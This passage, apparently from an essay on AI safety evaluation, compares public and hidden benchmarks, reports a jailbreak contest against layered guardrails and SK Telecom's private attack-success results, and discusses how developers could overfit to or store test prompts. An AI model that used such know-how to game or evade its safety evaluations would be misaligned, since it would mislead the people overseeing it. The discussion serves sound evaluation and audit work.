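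Entries can rank differently on public and hidden test sets, as a contest outside AI safety shows. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers a competition for AI agents that do industrial tasks, with a small public set of scenarios and a hidden one. The top public scores were near the maximum. Some teams reached them by suppressing errors that were common in the public scenarios, such as invented equipment identifiers, and this apparently caused new errors in the hidden ones. More robust designs ranked lower in public but did better on the hidden set. Kaggle's contests rarely had this problem, but most of them had much larger test sets. A developer who patches the failures on a list of 100 harmful requests is in much the same position as those teams.

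Some contests measure the attackers instead. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyzes a ten-day event in September 2025 with 11 challenges and 217 active players. About 98% of the players solved the first challenge and 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defense. The layers clearly made the attack harder, but about 74 players still succeeded, and each of them would be a concern for a company using the same defenses.

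### Developers' own tests

MLCommons left commercial models with secret parameters out of its jailbreak test, partly because their terms of service may forbid attacks and partly because the companies could store the prompts. For such models, the public depends more on what developers report about their own tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently. Companies differ in the attacks they consider, the number of tries they allow and the judges they use, so their figures are hard to compare. According to Stanford HAI, leading laboratories are disclosing less, and independent tests don't always confirm what developers report.

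SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small test in detail. The Korean company tested its A.X K2 model and three others on 224 private Korean prompts, which its staff wrote or collected at an internal event. About 78% of the prompts are conversations of several messages, which the common English lists hardly cover. The longest has 78 messages. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the answers. The table shows the attack success rate with and without "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers.

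| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 12.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| A.X K1 | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.1% | 40.6% |

A.X K2 is the safest of the four models without thinking, but Qwen3.5 is safer than it with thinking. The margins of error are between 4 and 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either lead. Most of SK Telecom's comparisons of ability use thinking mode, so combining those scores with the 12.1%, which was measured without thinking, would misdescribe the model. SK Telecom deserves credit for publishing the safety results for both modes.

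The large improvement over A.X K1 is harder to interpret. If people at the internal event were attacking A.X K1 and the company kept the prompts that worked, the older model would score especially badly on them. The company may also have used the results to improve the new model. It says it did this with another in-house test, of Korean ability, and attributes the gains on that test to repeated testing and retraining. It doesn't say whether it did the same with the 224 prompts. If it did, the set would not be held out, even though it is private.

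Developers can't see AILuminate's official prompts, but SK Telecom can see its own test prompts and keeps them secret only from others. This keeps the prompts out of other companies' training data, so the comparison is most trustworthy for Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1. SK Telecom could still fit its own model to the test. Even if a developer carefully separates its test prompts from its safety training data, the same people may write both. If they never think of asking for soup recipes in the form of a menu, the model won't learn to refuse such requests and the test won't detect the failure.

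### What secrecy costs

Hiding the prompts prevents some of the checks that have exposed weak results on public lists. Chouldechova and colleagues had to read the listed requests to question whether they were harmful, and nobody outside MLCommons and its reviewers can read the official AILuminate prompts. Readers can still check totals against each other, as with the error rates of the jailbreak judge, but only the totals MLCommons chose to publish.

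McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, accept that there is a trade-off between publishing a benchmark and keeping it secret. A public benchmark helps researchers improve their methods, but one that buyers or regulators rely on needs to stay valid for longer, which favors secrecy. They scored 26 benchmarks on how well they guard against 57 possible failures, and gave AILuminate credit for keeping its judge secret and for refusing tests on demand. These scores are expert estimates, and five reviewers who scored the same benchmark separately agreed only moderately. The general argument is sound, but six of the paper's 11 authors, including McGregor, also worked on AILuminate, so someone else should do the scoring.

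A developer who submits many versions can learn a little about a hidden test from each score. This is a minor problem for the full official set. If a developer submitted 20 versions, each with a true unsafe rate of 5%, and published the best result, the published rate would be about 0.4 percentage points too low. In a single category of 1,000 prompts, the error would be about 1.3 points. The theoretical worst-case errors are larger, but they require many more submissions than MLCommons is likely to allow.

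The prompts themselves can leak much faster. To test a commercial model, MLCommons usually has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, and the developer could store them all the first time. After that, MLCommons has to trust the developer not to use them. The best protection is probably the reserve prompts. If a new model scored clearly worse on those than on the earlier prompts, and a stored older model used as a control did not show the same gap, that would point to a leak.

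Outside auditors can restore some of the lost scrutiny. MLCommons keeps the jailbreak prompts, answers and human labels for authorized reviewers, and one of its member organizations has already examined the attacks. A review by someone with no ties to MLCommons or the tested companies would be more convincing. MLCommons could also publish official prompts once it replaces them. Researchers could then check whether the requests were harmful and whether the judge had scored the answers correctly, but only after people had used the grades.
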